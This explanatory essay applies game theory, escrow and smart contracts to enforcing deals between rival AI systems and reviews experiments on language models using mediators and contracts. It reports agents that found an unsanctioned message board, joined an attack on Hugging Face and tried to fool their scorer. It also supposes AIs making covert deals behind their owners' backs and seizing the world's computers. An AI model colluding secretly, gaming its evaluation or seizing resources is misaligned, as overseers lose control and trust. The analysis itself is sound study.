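# Jointly built enforcers, escrow and smart contracts for deals between AIs

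## Why a deal between rival AIs needs enforcing

Two AI systems with different goals can both benefit from a deal but not trust each other to keep it. Game theorists, security engineers and AI safety researchers have proposed ways to make such a deal binding, including locked-up deposits, programs that hold money, and a third AI that both sides build and put in charge. The problem is old, but much of this work is still theoretical.

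Suppose AI A and AI B each control many computers. A wants to prove theorems and B wants to design proteins, but each uses a good part of its capacity to break into the other's machines and guard its own. If they agreed to stop, both would have more computing power for their own goals. But once either one stops attacking and lowers its guard, the other does even better by breaking the agreement and attacking.

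Numbers make the trouble plain. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps the deal | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A breaks the deal** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the deal, A gets 2 points by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. If B breaks the deal, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. Either way, A gets one point more by breaking the deal, so it doesn't need to guess what B will do. B is in the same position, so it breaks the deal too. They end up with 1 point each, though they would have got 2 each by keeping the deal. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

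Neither party (an AI, together with the resources it controls) has misread the other, and neither needs to wish the other harm. Promises don't help, because they don't change any of the payoffs in the table. An enforcement device has to either change the payoffs, by making a party that cheats lose something, or remove the option to cheat.

### Agreeing on a deal and keeping it

A and B have to bargain over which deal to make, since many splits of the gains would leave both better off than fighting. They also need a way to make sure that both carry out the deal, and this problem of enforcement is the subject here.

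Two sides that agree on who would win a fight may still fail to settle on those terms if nothing enforces the deal. Wei Dai, the computer engineer who proposed the digital currency b-money in 1998, gives an example. Countries A and B both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine faces and B staying free on the tenth. The odds would be the same as in the war, and each side would save $1 trillion.

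But if the die favours B, nothing stops A from invading anyway, and A then wins nine times in ten. Rolling therefore raises A's chance of ruling B from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If B values its freedom at V trillion dollars, fighting at once is worth 0.1V − 1 to B, and rolling is worth 0.01V − 0.1, since it leads to war only one time in ten. Fighting is better for B whenever V is above 10, which is not a high value for a whole country's freedom. Compensation doesn't solve the problem either, because if B surrendered outright in return for a payment, A could take the payment back once it controlled B.

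Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, uses the term for cases where two sides can't reach a bargain they would both prefer because at least one would have an incentive to renege. He illustrates it with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff they may not get peace, even though they understand each other perfectly.

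Fearon also worked out when a first-strike advantage rules out every deal that could hold without enforcement. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, a surprise attack wins with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Either side can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from attacking first, so each needs at least 0.6 of the prize to stay peaceful. Those shares add up to 1.2, which is more than the whole prize. If both attack at the same moment with even odds, each expects only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so both would prefer an equal split that somebody enforced. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages between states are often this large; he thought they more often narrow the range of workable deals. Nobody knows how large the advantage would be between AIs that attack each other's software. Fearon also described other forms of the problem, such as a rising power's inability to commit to restraint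 once it is strong, and Powell (2006) later argued that one basic mechanism underlies them all.

### What AI agents already do

AI agents, meaning AI models that take actions such as browsing, coding or paying, already do business with each other. In June 2026, Mastercard launched a service that lets agents complete transactions with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). That month, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents can hire and pay one another on their own (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). By October, Mastercard's head of product was calling the arrival of personal agents such as Muse a "turning point" for this kind of commerce, according to Roberts's *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026).

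On 7 February 2026, an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted a plan for an "Agent Escrow Protocol". *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reprints the post, which starts from the case where one agent pays another for a service and never receives it.

Agents can also coordinate on a large scale without any enforcement device. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the AI evaluator METR, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. They sent over 70,000 messages and files on it, and in some 700 cases joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents invented rules such as HOLD and VETO, but some agents ignored them. When one agent tried to put off an experiment that it had promised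 to run, even though running it risked failing its own task, another could only argue with it and write "please honor commit".

Most of those agents shared the goal of finding a way to fool the program that scored them, so goodwill and nagging were fairly effective. Both would be less effective between rivals. Deals over power between misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals depart from what their developers intended) remain hypothetical.

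### Why the usual remedies may fail

People mostly keep their deals without special enforcement mechanisms, because of courts, reputations and the hope of future business. Why could AIs not do the same?

Courts can order the company that owns an AI to pay damages. They have much less power over an AI that made a deal behind its owner's back, and neither AI could ask a judge to enforce such a deal without revealing it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) claims more broadly that nobody can shame an agent into compliance, imprison it or meaningfully fine it. The claim about fines is too strong, because an agent that has money can lose it if someone else controls the money when the fine is due. But that control is hard to secure if the agent is powerful enough to defy the collector.

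Reputation deters cheating by agents that will keep trading under the same name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modelled an agent that can cheat once, keep what it takes, and start again with a damaged reputation or a new identity. The agent stays honest only if its current reputation is worth more than what it can steal plus the value of starting over, minus the cost of switching. Suppose its reputation will earn it 100, a fresh start will earn it 70 and switching costs 5. The agent then gains by stealing anything above 35. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also attracts bigger jobs, which offer more to steal. Gatta and colleagues consider supplementing reputation with stakes that an agent forfeits if it cheats, but they warn that a large stake also makes honest work more expensive.

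Reputation systems are weak because they need identities that last, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also says, and an agent may be able to come back under a new one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses three possible fixes: keeping permanent records of which AI created which, having new agents inherit their maker's reputation or start on probation, and setting up registries that remove offenders. These could work well for ordinary commerce, where an agent that loses its registration loses its customers, but they would have little effect on two AIs that can get what they want without customers.

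An AI can also change while keeping the same name. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that agents might choose what to store in memory, their preferences might shift over the course of a game, and humans might try to reprogram them. After such a change, even a long record of honest dealing may not predict how the AI will behave.

The remaining option is repeated dealing, in which A and B play the game in the table over and over. Suppose each refuses to cooperate ever again after a single breach, and values a payoff one round from now at δ times the same payoff today, where δ is between 0 and 1. Keeping the deal forever is worth 2/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth 3 today and 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Keeping the deal is worth at least as much as breaking it whenever δ is 1/2 or more. So two patient AIs that expect to keep making small trades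 with each other for a long time may not need an enforcer.

The calculation assumes that there is a later round. An AI that expects its owner to retrain or delete it next month has little reason to care about later rounds, so its δ is low. And if a single deal settles everything, such as which AI controls most of the world's computers, an AI that cheats successfully can delete its victim or leave it helpless. Fearon makes the same point about his gunslingers. Repetition cannot help in such cases, however long the future is, because the victim may not survive to play another round.

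Unlike people, AIs could read each other's source code before they act. Hadfield and Koh cite work on games in which programs do this, where cooperation can be stable even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But each AI has to know that the code it was shown is the code the other will run, and has to be able to work out from it what the other will do. Working that out is very hard with today's neural networks, whose workings Hadfield and Koh describe as still largely mysterious.

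### Devices that could bind the parties

If A and B cannot rely on any of this, they can try to build their own means of enforcement. In escrow, they put resources outside their own control, to be released or forfeited under conditions they agreed on in advance. A smart contract is a program that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it. In joint construction, A and B design and build a third AI together, each watching the whole process, and empower it to carry out their deal or punish a breach. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested something close to this as a way for two AIs to avoid costs of trading such as contract enforcement. Any third system that the parties empower like this is called an enforcer. It is similar to the mediators of game theory, which act for whoever delegates to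 them.

Whether such a device would work depends on the answers to a few questions, and the deal between A and B shows why each question matters.

- Who holds the power? An enforcer strong enough to seize A's computers when A cheats could also seize them when A has not.
- Who checks the holder? Both parties have a motive to slip in a hidden flaw that favours them.
- How does it learn the facts? A ledger can record that a payment went through. It has no record of whether A's machines attacked B's last night.
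- What can it reach? A program that controls digital money can take A's deposit but cannot unplug A's data centre.

### Hashes and signatures

Two tools from cryptography turn up in nearly every design.

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different one. With a sound procedure, nobody has a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string. So if A and B agree on a program a million lines long, each can write down its hash, typically 64 characters, and later check any copy by computing that copy's hash. A match shows that the copy is the program they agreed on, but not that the program is any good.

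A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a message. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The signer uses the secret key to produce a signature from the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone alters the message afterwards, the check fails.

The agents on the message board started signing messages after one of them accidentally posted under another's name. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents that had published keys by the end of 13 July, and 429 signed messages. Nothing tied those keys to any earlier proof of identity, so a signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. One agent seems to have trusted a signed message without checking the signature. A full copy of an AI may also include its secret key, in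 which case both copies can sign. Even a perfect signature doesn't change the payoffs. A can sign its promise to B and then break it, and B's proof of the promise is of no use without someone to enforce it.

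## What reliable enforcement would make possible

Suppose A and B had an enforcement device that always did exactly what they set it up to do, without ever breaking down, being bribed or getting the facts wrong. Nobody has such a device, but assuming one lets us work out how much A and B could gain from reliable enforcement before asking how they could get such enforcement.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a party cooperates if it keeps the deal and defects if it breaks it. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither party could do better by changing only its own choice. Without enforcement, the only equilibrium of the game between A and B is for both to defect.

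### A mediator that plays for both sides

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006; full version 2009) proposed a mediator, a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. It can't force anyone to delegate.

Tennenholtz (2008), in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, shows how such a mediator solves the prisoner's dilemma. If both parties delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that one. Each party now has three options, and with the payoffs used so far, A gets the following:

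| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows show that delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and is better if B also delegates. If B cooperates on its own, the mediator defects for A because only A has delegated, so A gets 3 points either way. If B defects, A gets 1 either way. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating but only 1 by defecting, because the mediator defects for B when A doesn't delegate. A can therefore delegate without trusting B. The same is true for B, and if both delegate, they get 2 points each.

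The second half of the rule is essential because if the mediator cooperated even when only A delegated, B could defect and collect 3 points, leaving A no better off than without the mediator.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If A is sure that B will defect, A gets 1 point whether it defects or delegates, so it has no reason to use the mediator. But even a small chance that B delegates makes delegating the better choice for A.

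A rich and trusted outsider could get rid of the bad equilibrium for free. Suppose it promises a bonus of 0.1 to any party that delegates when the other doesn't. Delegating then gives A 3.1 instead of 3 if B cooperates without delegating, 1.1 instead of 1 if B defects, and 2 instead of 1 if B delegates, so it is strictly better than defecting whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both delegate and the outsider pays nothing. Tennenholtz describes a general result that an outsider who can only promise payments can bring about an outcome at no cost exactly when that outcome is already an equilibrium. So promises that cost nothing can steer A and B towards a mediator, but they couldn't produce cooperation in the original game, where mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

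With more than two parties, a group might abandon the mediator together. Tennenholtz reports a result for symmetric games, in which every party has the same options and payoffs. If the number of parties is divisible by k! (1 × 2 × … × k), some mediator achieves the highest possible total payoff, and no group of up to k parties can make all its members better off by leaving. With six AIs, such a mediator is guaranteed to exist for groups of up to three. Extending the guarantee to groups of four requires the number of AIs to be a multiple of 24. For other numbers, a suitable mediator may or may not exist.

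### Joint plans and fallbacks

A and B could go further and hand all their resources to a jointly built machine, which would carry out whatever plan they agreed on. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) analyses a game that matches this arrangement almost exactly. Each party submits a joint plan for both of them and a fallback for itself alone. The machine runs the joint plan if both parties submitted the same one, and otherwise runs the two fallbacks.

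If each party writes rules about the other's behaviour, such as "cooperate if B cooperates", the rules can be impossible to satisfy together. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. This can't happen in the joint-machine game, because the machine only compares what the parties have submitted.

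What A and B can achieve with such a machine depends on each party's security value, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, but no more, because B might defect too. Kalai and colleagues proved that any joint plan that gives each party at least its security value can be an equilibrium.

In the proof, both parties submit the plan, and each adds the fallback that most limits the other's payoff. If A submits a different plan instead, the mismatch triggers B's fallback, which holds A to its security value at most. The original plan gives A at least that much, so A gains nothing by switching. The same is true for B. Conversely, a plan that gives a party less than its security value cannot be an equilibrium, because that party could guarantee itself more by submitting something else.

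The plan can be a lottery, which the parties can run without trusting each other. Each submits a number between 0 and 1, and the machine adds the two and drops any whole number, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If B picks its number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever A picks. A therefore can't rig the draw if it has to choose before seeing B's number. Kalai and colleagues suggest one way to seal the choices. A party can commit to a secret 0 or 1 by writing down a product of either two or three large primes, and reveal the primes later. This relies on the belief that counting the prime factors of a very large number is hard.

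Lotteries matter most when only one side can have something. Suppose A and B each decide whether to move into a market. If both move in, they get 1 point each. If only one does, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both stay out, they get nothing. No single pair of choices gives both more than 1, but if they toss a fair coin to decide who moves in, each gets 5 on average. Kalai and colleagues compare this with weaker devices. If A and B see the same random signal and then choose freely, each gets only 1. In an earlier model by Tennenholtz, where they use programs that read each other's code but draw their random numbers separately, the best equal result is about 2.8 each.

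The loser of the coin toss gets 0 but could get 1 by moving in anyway, so the machine has to enforce the result. Dai's die-roll example lacked a reliable machine, which would have stopped the stronger country from invading after it lost.

### Unfair deals hold just as well

A deal could be an even lottery between mutual cooperation, which pays 2 and 2, and a round in which A cooperates while B defects, which pays A 0 and B 3. On average A gets 1 and B gets 2.5. A gains nothing compared with mutual defection, but it gets its security value, so the deal can be an equilibrium, just as the fair one can. If the chance of exploitation is 49% instead of 50%, A expects 1.02 and B expects 2.49. If this is B's final offer, A is strictly better off accepting it than defecting.

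Perfect enforcement does not settle how A and B divide the gains from a deal. It may even make bargaining harder, since both know they will be held to whatever they sign.

Threats can make the deal worse still for one side. Suppose B can also wreck everything, which leaves both parties with −5 whatever A does. A's security value then falls from 1 to −5. B can now submit a plan in which A always cooperates and B always defects, with wrecking as the fallback. A gets 0 by submitting the same plan and −5 by refusing, so it does better by going along, even though it would have got 1 if neither side had built a machine and both had defected. The theorem doesn't predict that B would do this, or that A would give in. But a device that reliably carries out agreements can also reliably carry out threats, if the parties let each other program the fallbacks freely.

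As with the mediator, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If B defects without submitting a plan, A's plan can't match anything, and A may as well defect too. Even if A and B both want to cooperate, the machine runs the fallbacks if they submit slightly different lotteries. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction needs a lot of coordination, and suggest a default plan that parties could accept, such as the one with the highest total payoff. Their proof covers only two parties who know each other's payoffs. With three or more, the result might depend on whether some of them can coordinate in secret.

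### Paying each other to cooperate

Mediators and joint machines choose actions for the parties. A contract with side payments lets the parties choose their own actions but moves some of the payoff from one to the other afterwards. For example, A and B could agree that whoever defects pays the other 2 points:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

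If both defect, the two fines cancel out. Whatever B does, A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Any fine above 1 would make cooperating the better choice for A. Once both have signed, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, though either could refuse to sign in the first place.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of devices for getting AI models to cooperate, reports that one-sided binding promises don't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a result it credits to Jackson and Wilkie (2005). Each party makes such a promise without needing the other's signature. For example, A might promise to pay B for cooperating, and B might promise the same to A.

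The reason is easiest to see with higher stakes. Suppose each party gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a party that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets −1. Suppose also that both have made promises that would lead to mutual cooperation. A can do better by instead promising B a ruinous sum if A ever cooperates, which locks A into defecting, and slightly more than 1 point if B cooperates. B then cooperates, because it would get 0 by defecting and gets slightly more than −1 + 1 = 0 by cooperating. A ends up with almost 4 − 1 = 3 points, which is more than 2. B could do the same to A, so each would hold out for about 3 points. But they never have more than 4 to share, so no pair of promises that leads to mutual cooperation is stable. With the payoffs in the original table, A would gain nothing by changing its promises this way, since 3 − 1 = 2.

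A contract that takes effect only when both parties have signed closes this loophole, because A can't replace the agreed terms with a bribe of its own.

Payments can also make deals possible where a mediator has nothing to offer. Tewolde and colleagues give essentially this example. A can do a job that is worth 10 to B and nothing to A, or spend its time on something worth 1 to itself. A mediator can't help, because A prefers its own work and B has no action to offer in return. But if B commits to pay 5 for the job, A does it and both end up with 5. This requires a form of payment that both parties value. Computing time would probably work for an AI that proves theorems and one that designs proteins, but Tewolde and colleagues warn that such transfers are often impossible.

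### Do AI models use these devices?

The first experiments used small programs that learned by trial and error. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside the agents it was meant to serve. When they trained it only to maximise the agents' total payoff, agents sometimes refused to delegate, because its plans didn't suit them or because they could exploit those who did. Adding constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each agent helped. So did making each decision to delegate last for more steps of the game, which gave the mediator more power.

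Haupt and colleagues (2024) did similar work with contracts. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) write in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that the agents in that line of research only had to settle a parameter of a contract whose form was fixed. Tewolde and colleagues add that some of these contracts rule out wasteful outcomes but can divide the gains very unequally.

Language models can write the terms themselves. Tewolde and colleagues tested this with six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and paired the models in every combination, collecting over 50,000 decisions. One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs used for A and B. The others were a price war between two sellers, an investment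 game that depends on trust, and a three-player game about whether to pay into a common pot.

In the tests of mediators and contracts, each model designed and proposed a mediator or contract. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of and played the game with the winner in place. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the more familiar remedies of repeated play and reputation. In the table below, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

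| Device | Average over all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | not measured |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which the models that scored best became more common over 1,000 steps. With no device, selection eliminated the few cooperators. With a mediator or a contract, selection favoured cooperators, because the models that handled the devices badly became less common. GPT-4o handled them worst. In some cases it identified delegating as its best option but then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

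This is encouraging because it suggests that competition between AIs needn't erode cooperation if enforcement is available. But the simulation only changed how common the six models were. Tewolde and colleagues didn't train any model to look for loopholes, and they leave open how well the devices would hold up against agents built to find them.

Most of the proposals were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, though the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Cooperating was at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did, under 94% of the contracts for the common pot and 81% of those for the prisoner's dilemma. Most models wrote a working contract for the trust game only 50% to 67% of the time. A single good proposal was often enough, because the other players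 would vote for it.

A contract that secures cooperation can still be a bad deal for one of the signatories. In the common-pot game, players get 1 point each if nobody contributes and 1.5 each if everybody does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.04 without any device and 0.85 with contracts, although its results varied widely. The small Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than full cooperation could give it without transfers from other players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in its contracts. In a dispute over real resources, an AI with this weakness would sign away some of its share, and a reliable enforcer would hold it to the agreement.

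### Contracts in code and contracts in words

Wyse and colleagues asked whether it matters how the parties write down their contract. They built a board game, CT-Bench, in which two players cross a grid of red and blue squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. Players can promise to pay for each other's steps, but they can also break these promises. Without contracts, the six models tested broke 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B.

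In some games the players could negotiate a binding contract before moving. One version turned the agreed terms into a short piece of code listing the squares where one player had to pay for the other. The game then moved the chips automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. Another version kept the terms in ordinary language, and before each move a separate AI model read the whole negotiation and decided whether the contract covered that move.

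On boards where neither player could finish without the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games with no contract. Contracts in code raised this to 79%, but contracts in ordinary language lowered it to 46%.

Bad judging doesn't seem to explain the drop. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 moves that the judge approved, though they didn't count moves it wrongly refused. In both versions, the players negotiated contracts that covered about 2.6 squares per game. They needed four, so they had to make extra trades during play. With a contract in ordinary language, they accepted half as many of these trades, 0.7 per game against 1.4. When they turned down a trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% when the contract was in code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on an agreement that didn't cover everything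 they needed. If they are right, even a perfectly enforced contract can do harm by making the parties stop cooperating in other ways.

On other boards, one player could finish alone while the other needed help. Contracts written in code raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A hard bargainer in the stronger position would have demanded more, and the models may have missed their chances to do so. When the contracts instead let players promise each other points for finishing, the terms on these boards were often lopsided. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger player first demanded 20 points, then settled for 18, and promised nothing in return.

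In a smaller test, Wyse and colleagues paired different models on boards where each player needed the other. When Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it broke 96 of its 102 promises and scored 51.5 on average, while GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. With contracts in code, GPT-4.1's score rose to 48.5 and Qwen's to 65.2. Qwen's gain fits the theory that a party can do better when it can't break its promises.

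The evidence for most of the CT-Bench results is weaker than this pairing suggests. The main tests matched each model only with a copy of itself, and every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each type of contract. The players also met only once, on a small board that both could see in full.

In both studies, the program that ran the game enforced the deals. In CoopEval, it made the mediator's moves and adjusted the scores. In CT-Bench, it took chips from one player and gave them to the other. No model could hide its chips, tamper with the program or refuse to hand over what it owed. The experiments therefore give evidence about how well AI models draft and use enforceable deals, but not about whether rival AIs could get their deals enforced. Outside a game, if A owed B a fine in computing time, A would still control the computers when the fine fell due and could refuse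 to provide the time.

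## Escrow: locking up something worth losing

In escrow, A and B each deposit something valuable, before the deal starts, with a holder that neither of them controls. The holder returns a deposit only if the party that made it kept the deal, so the penalty for cheating is losing the deposit.

For a truce over hacking, the steps might be:

1. A and B agree on the terms (no attacks for a month), the size of the deposits and what counts as a breach.
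2. Each gives its deposit to the holder. The truce starts once the holder has both, so neither party has to go first.
3. A and B stop attacking and put the freed computers to better use.
4. At the end of the month, somebody checks whether either of them attacked.
5. The holder returns the deposit of a party that kept the truce. If a party broke it, the holder destroys that party's deposit or gives it to the victim.

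Paying the deposit to the victim gives B a reason to fake an attack by A, though it sounds fairer than destroying the deposit. Destroying it removes that incentive but leaves a real victim with nothing.

### How large the deposit has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, a party gains 1 point by breaking the deal, whatever the other party does. If it then loses a deposit of d points with probability q, its average loss is qd points. The deposit deters cheating if qd is greater than 1.

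If the check catches every breach, q is 1 and any deposit above 1 is enough. With a deposit of 1.5, the payoffs become:

| | B keeps the deal | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| **A breaks the deal** | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Keeping the deal is now better for A in both columns. But if the check catches only half of all breaches, a cheat loses an average of 0.75 from the same deposit and still gains 0.25 overall. To deter cheating, the deposit then has to be above 2.

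The check may also condemn an honest party, with probability f. On average, a cheat then loses only (q − f)d more than an honest party, and this difference must exceed 1 to deter cheating. With q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the deposit must be above 2.5. An honest party then loses a little over 0.25 on average, which is tolerable because the deal is worth 1 point more to it than fighting. With f = 0.3, the deposit must be above 5 and an honest party loses more than 1.5 on average, so both parties would rather fight. With these payoffs, escrow is worth using only if the check is more than twice as likely to condemn a cheat as an honest party.

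A bigger difficulty is that A may stand to gain far more than 1. Suppose A could seize most of the world's computers while B's guard is down, A values this at 1,000, and everything A could lock up is worth 10. Even with a perfect check, the deposit deters A only if A thinks the attack has less than a 1% chance of success. Even the 1% figure is optimistic, because an AI that controlled most of the world's computers could probably take its deposit back from the holder too.

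### Taking away the gain from cheating

Where the deposit can't be large enough, the parties can try to structure the deal so that they gain less by cheating. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, did this for the sale of a digital file. Both sides lock deposits in a smart contract. The contract stores the file's hash, so it can itself check whether the seller sent the right file.

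Say the price is 10, the file is worth 15 to the buyer, and each deposit is 2. The seller publishes the contract and puts in its 2. The buyer puts in 12, the price plus its own deposit. The seller then sends the signed, encrypted file directly to the buyer.

If the file matches the hash, the buyer approves it, and the contract pays the seller and returns both deposits. If it doesn't match, the buyer forwards the seller's signed message to the contract. The contract compares the hashes, returns the buyer's 12 and takes the seller's deposit. A buyer that complains about a correct file loses its deposit, and the seller still gets paid.

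Once it has the file, the buyer ends up with 15 − 10 = 5 if it approves and 3 if it complains falsely. It paid before the file arrived, so it can't keep the price by cheating, and a deposit of 0.01 would deter it just as well as a deposit of 2. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honest trade is the only stable outcome for any deposits above zero.

The rules as described seem to leave a gap, though. If the seller sends garbage that nobody can decrypt, the buyer has no evidence that the contract would accept. The buyer loses its payment and its deposit, 12 in all, if it forwards the garbage, but only 10 if it approves it, and then the seller gets the full price for nothing. The analysis doesn't include approving garbage among the buyer's moves.

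The design also requires the buyer to know the hash of a file it has never seen, so someone must have vouched for the file beforehand. A and B couldn't use it for their truce, because a month without attacks can't be hashed.

### Deposits that burn together

Some escrow designs don't check whether the trade went well. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari describe two earlier systems, BitHalo and BitBay, in which buyer and seller lock deposits, trade outside the system, and get their deposits back only if both confirm that all went well. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes a similar escrow for physical goods, in which buyer and seller each lock up twice the price. Once the buyer confirms delivery, the buyer can withdraw the price and the seller can withdraw three times the price.

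If the price is 10, the buyer and seller have locked up 40 between them. After delivery, the buyer has the goods and also decides whether anyone gets the money. It can threaten never to confirm delivery unless the seller pays it 15 on the side. A seller that gives in gets 30 from the escrow and keeps 15 after the side payment, while one that refuses may get nothing.

The buyer would lose 10 by carrying out its threat to withhold confirmation, so the seller might refuse to pay. But an AI buyer might be able to make the threat credible, for instance by showing the seller that its code confirms only after a payment. The seller can also take advantage of the buyer by delivering a broken item and pointing out that the buyer gets 10 back by confirming and nothing by refusing.

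Larger deposits make this worse, because each side will pay more to avoid losing them. A rival may also refuse without being bribed. By refusing, the buyer destroys 30 of the seller's money and loses 10 of its own, which could be worthwhile if it expects to fight the seller later.

The contract with the hash has a milder form of the same problem. If the buyer never responds, everything stays locked, which costs the buyer 2 and the seller 12. A deadline after which silence counts as approval would fix that. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover parties willing to take a loss to hurt the other side.

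### Why two strangers can't swap fairly on their own

A and B might try to swap directly, without the holder. Computer scientists call this the problem of fair exchange. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets three requirements. If both sides follow the rules, each gets the item it wanted. For an honest party, the exchange always comes to a definite end. If anyone cheats, no honest party gains or loses anything valuable.

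Swapping at the same instant would solve the problem, but a file crosses a network bit by bit, and either side can cut the connection once it has enough. Pagnia and Gärtner proved in 1999 that fair exchange is impossible without a trusted third party. *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves a similar result even for networks where messages arrive on time.

The intuition comes from working backward from the last message. Suppose an exchange protects both sides and ends after a fixed number of messages, with A sending the last one. A has nothing left to receive, so it can skip that message. The exchange protects B even then, so B must already have its item, and the last message was unnecessary. The same is true of the message before it, and so on until no messages are left and nobody has exchanged anything.

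But the third party doesn't have to handle every trade. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a protocol for exchanging digital signatures that needs the third party only if one side cheats or crashes, and Schunter studied the same approach in *Optimistic fair exchange* (2000). In a version that Pagnia and colleagues describe, A encrypts its item with a random key, encrypts that key so that only the third party can read it, signs the package and sends it to B. B can't open the package but knows that the third party can, so it sends its own item. Normally A then sends its item unencrypted. If A doesn't, B takes the package to the third party.

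If the package contains rubbish, A's signature proves that A is to blame. B still doesn't have the item, so A would need to have left a deposit to compensate B. Pagnia and colleagues rank compensation below delivery as a form of fairness, because it isn't what the parties set out to get.

Calling the third party only in disputes can give one side an advantage. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that this happens in any such protocol that is fair and lets both sides finish in good time, if one player waits patiently instead of calling the third party. The other player can then reach a point where it alone decides whether the deal goes through, and could use the time to look for a better offer.

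### Exchange in small pieces

A and B can also limit the damage by splitting up the exchange. Suppose they have different kinds of chips, and A wants to trade ten hours on its machines for ten hours on B's. Each hour is worth 1 to the giver and 2 to the receiver, so the full swap leaves each 10 better off. If A gives all ten hours first, B can give nothing back, and A loses 10.

If A and B take turns, one hour at a time, with A going first, A never risks more than one hour. After A's third hour, B can save 1 by stopping. If B carries on, it loses 1 and then gains 1 in each of the seven remaining rounds, so carrying on is better by 6.

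This fails at the last hour. Once A has given its tenth hour, B has nothing more to gain and saves 1 by keeping its own. A can foresee this, so it won't give its tenth hour. B's ninth hour then becomes the last one, and B has no reason to give that either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier hour, so two parties that both follow it never start.

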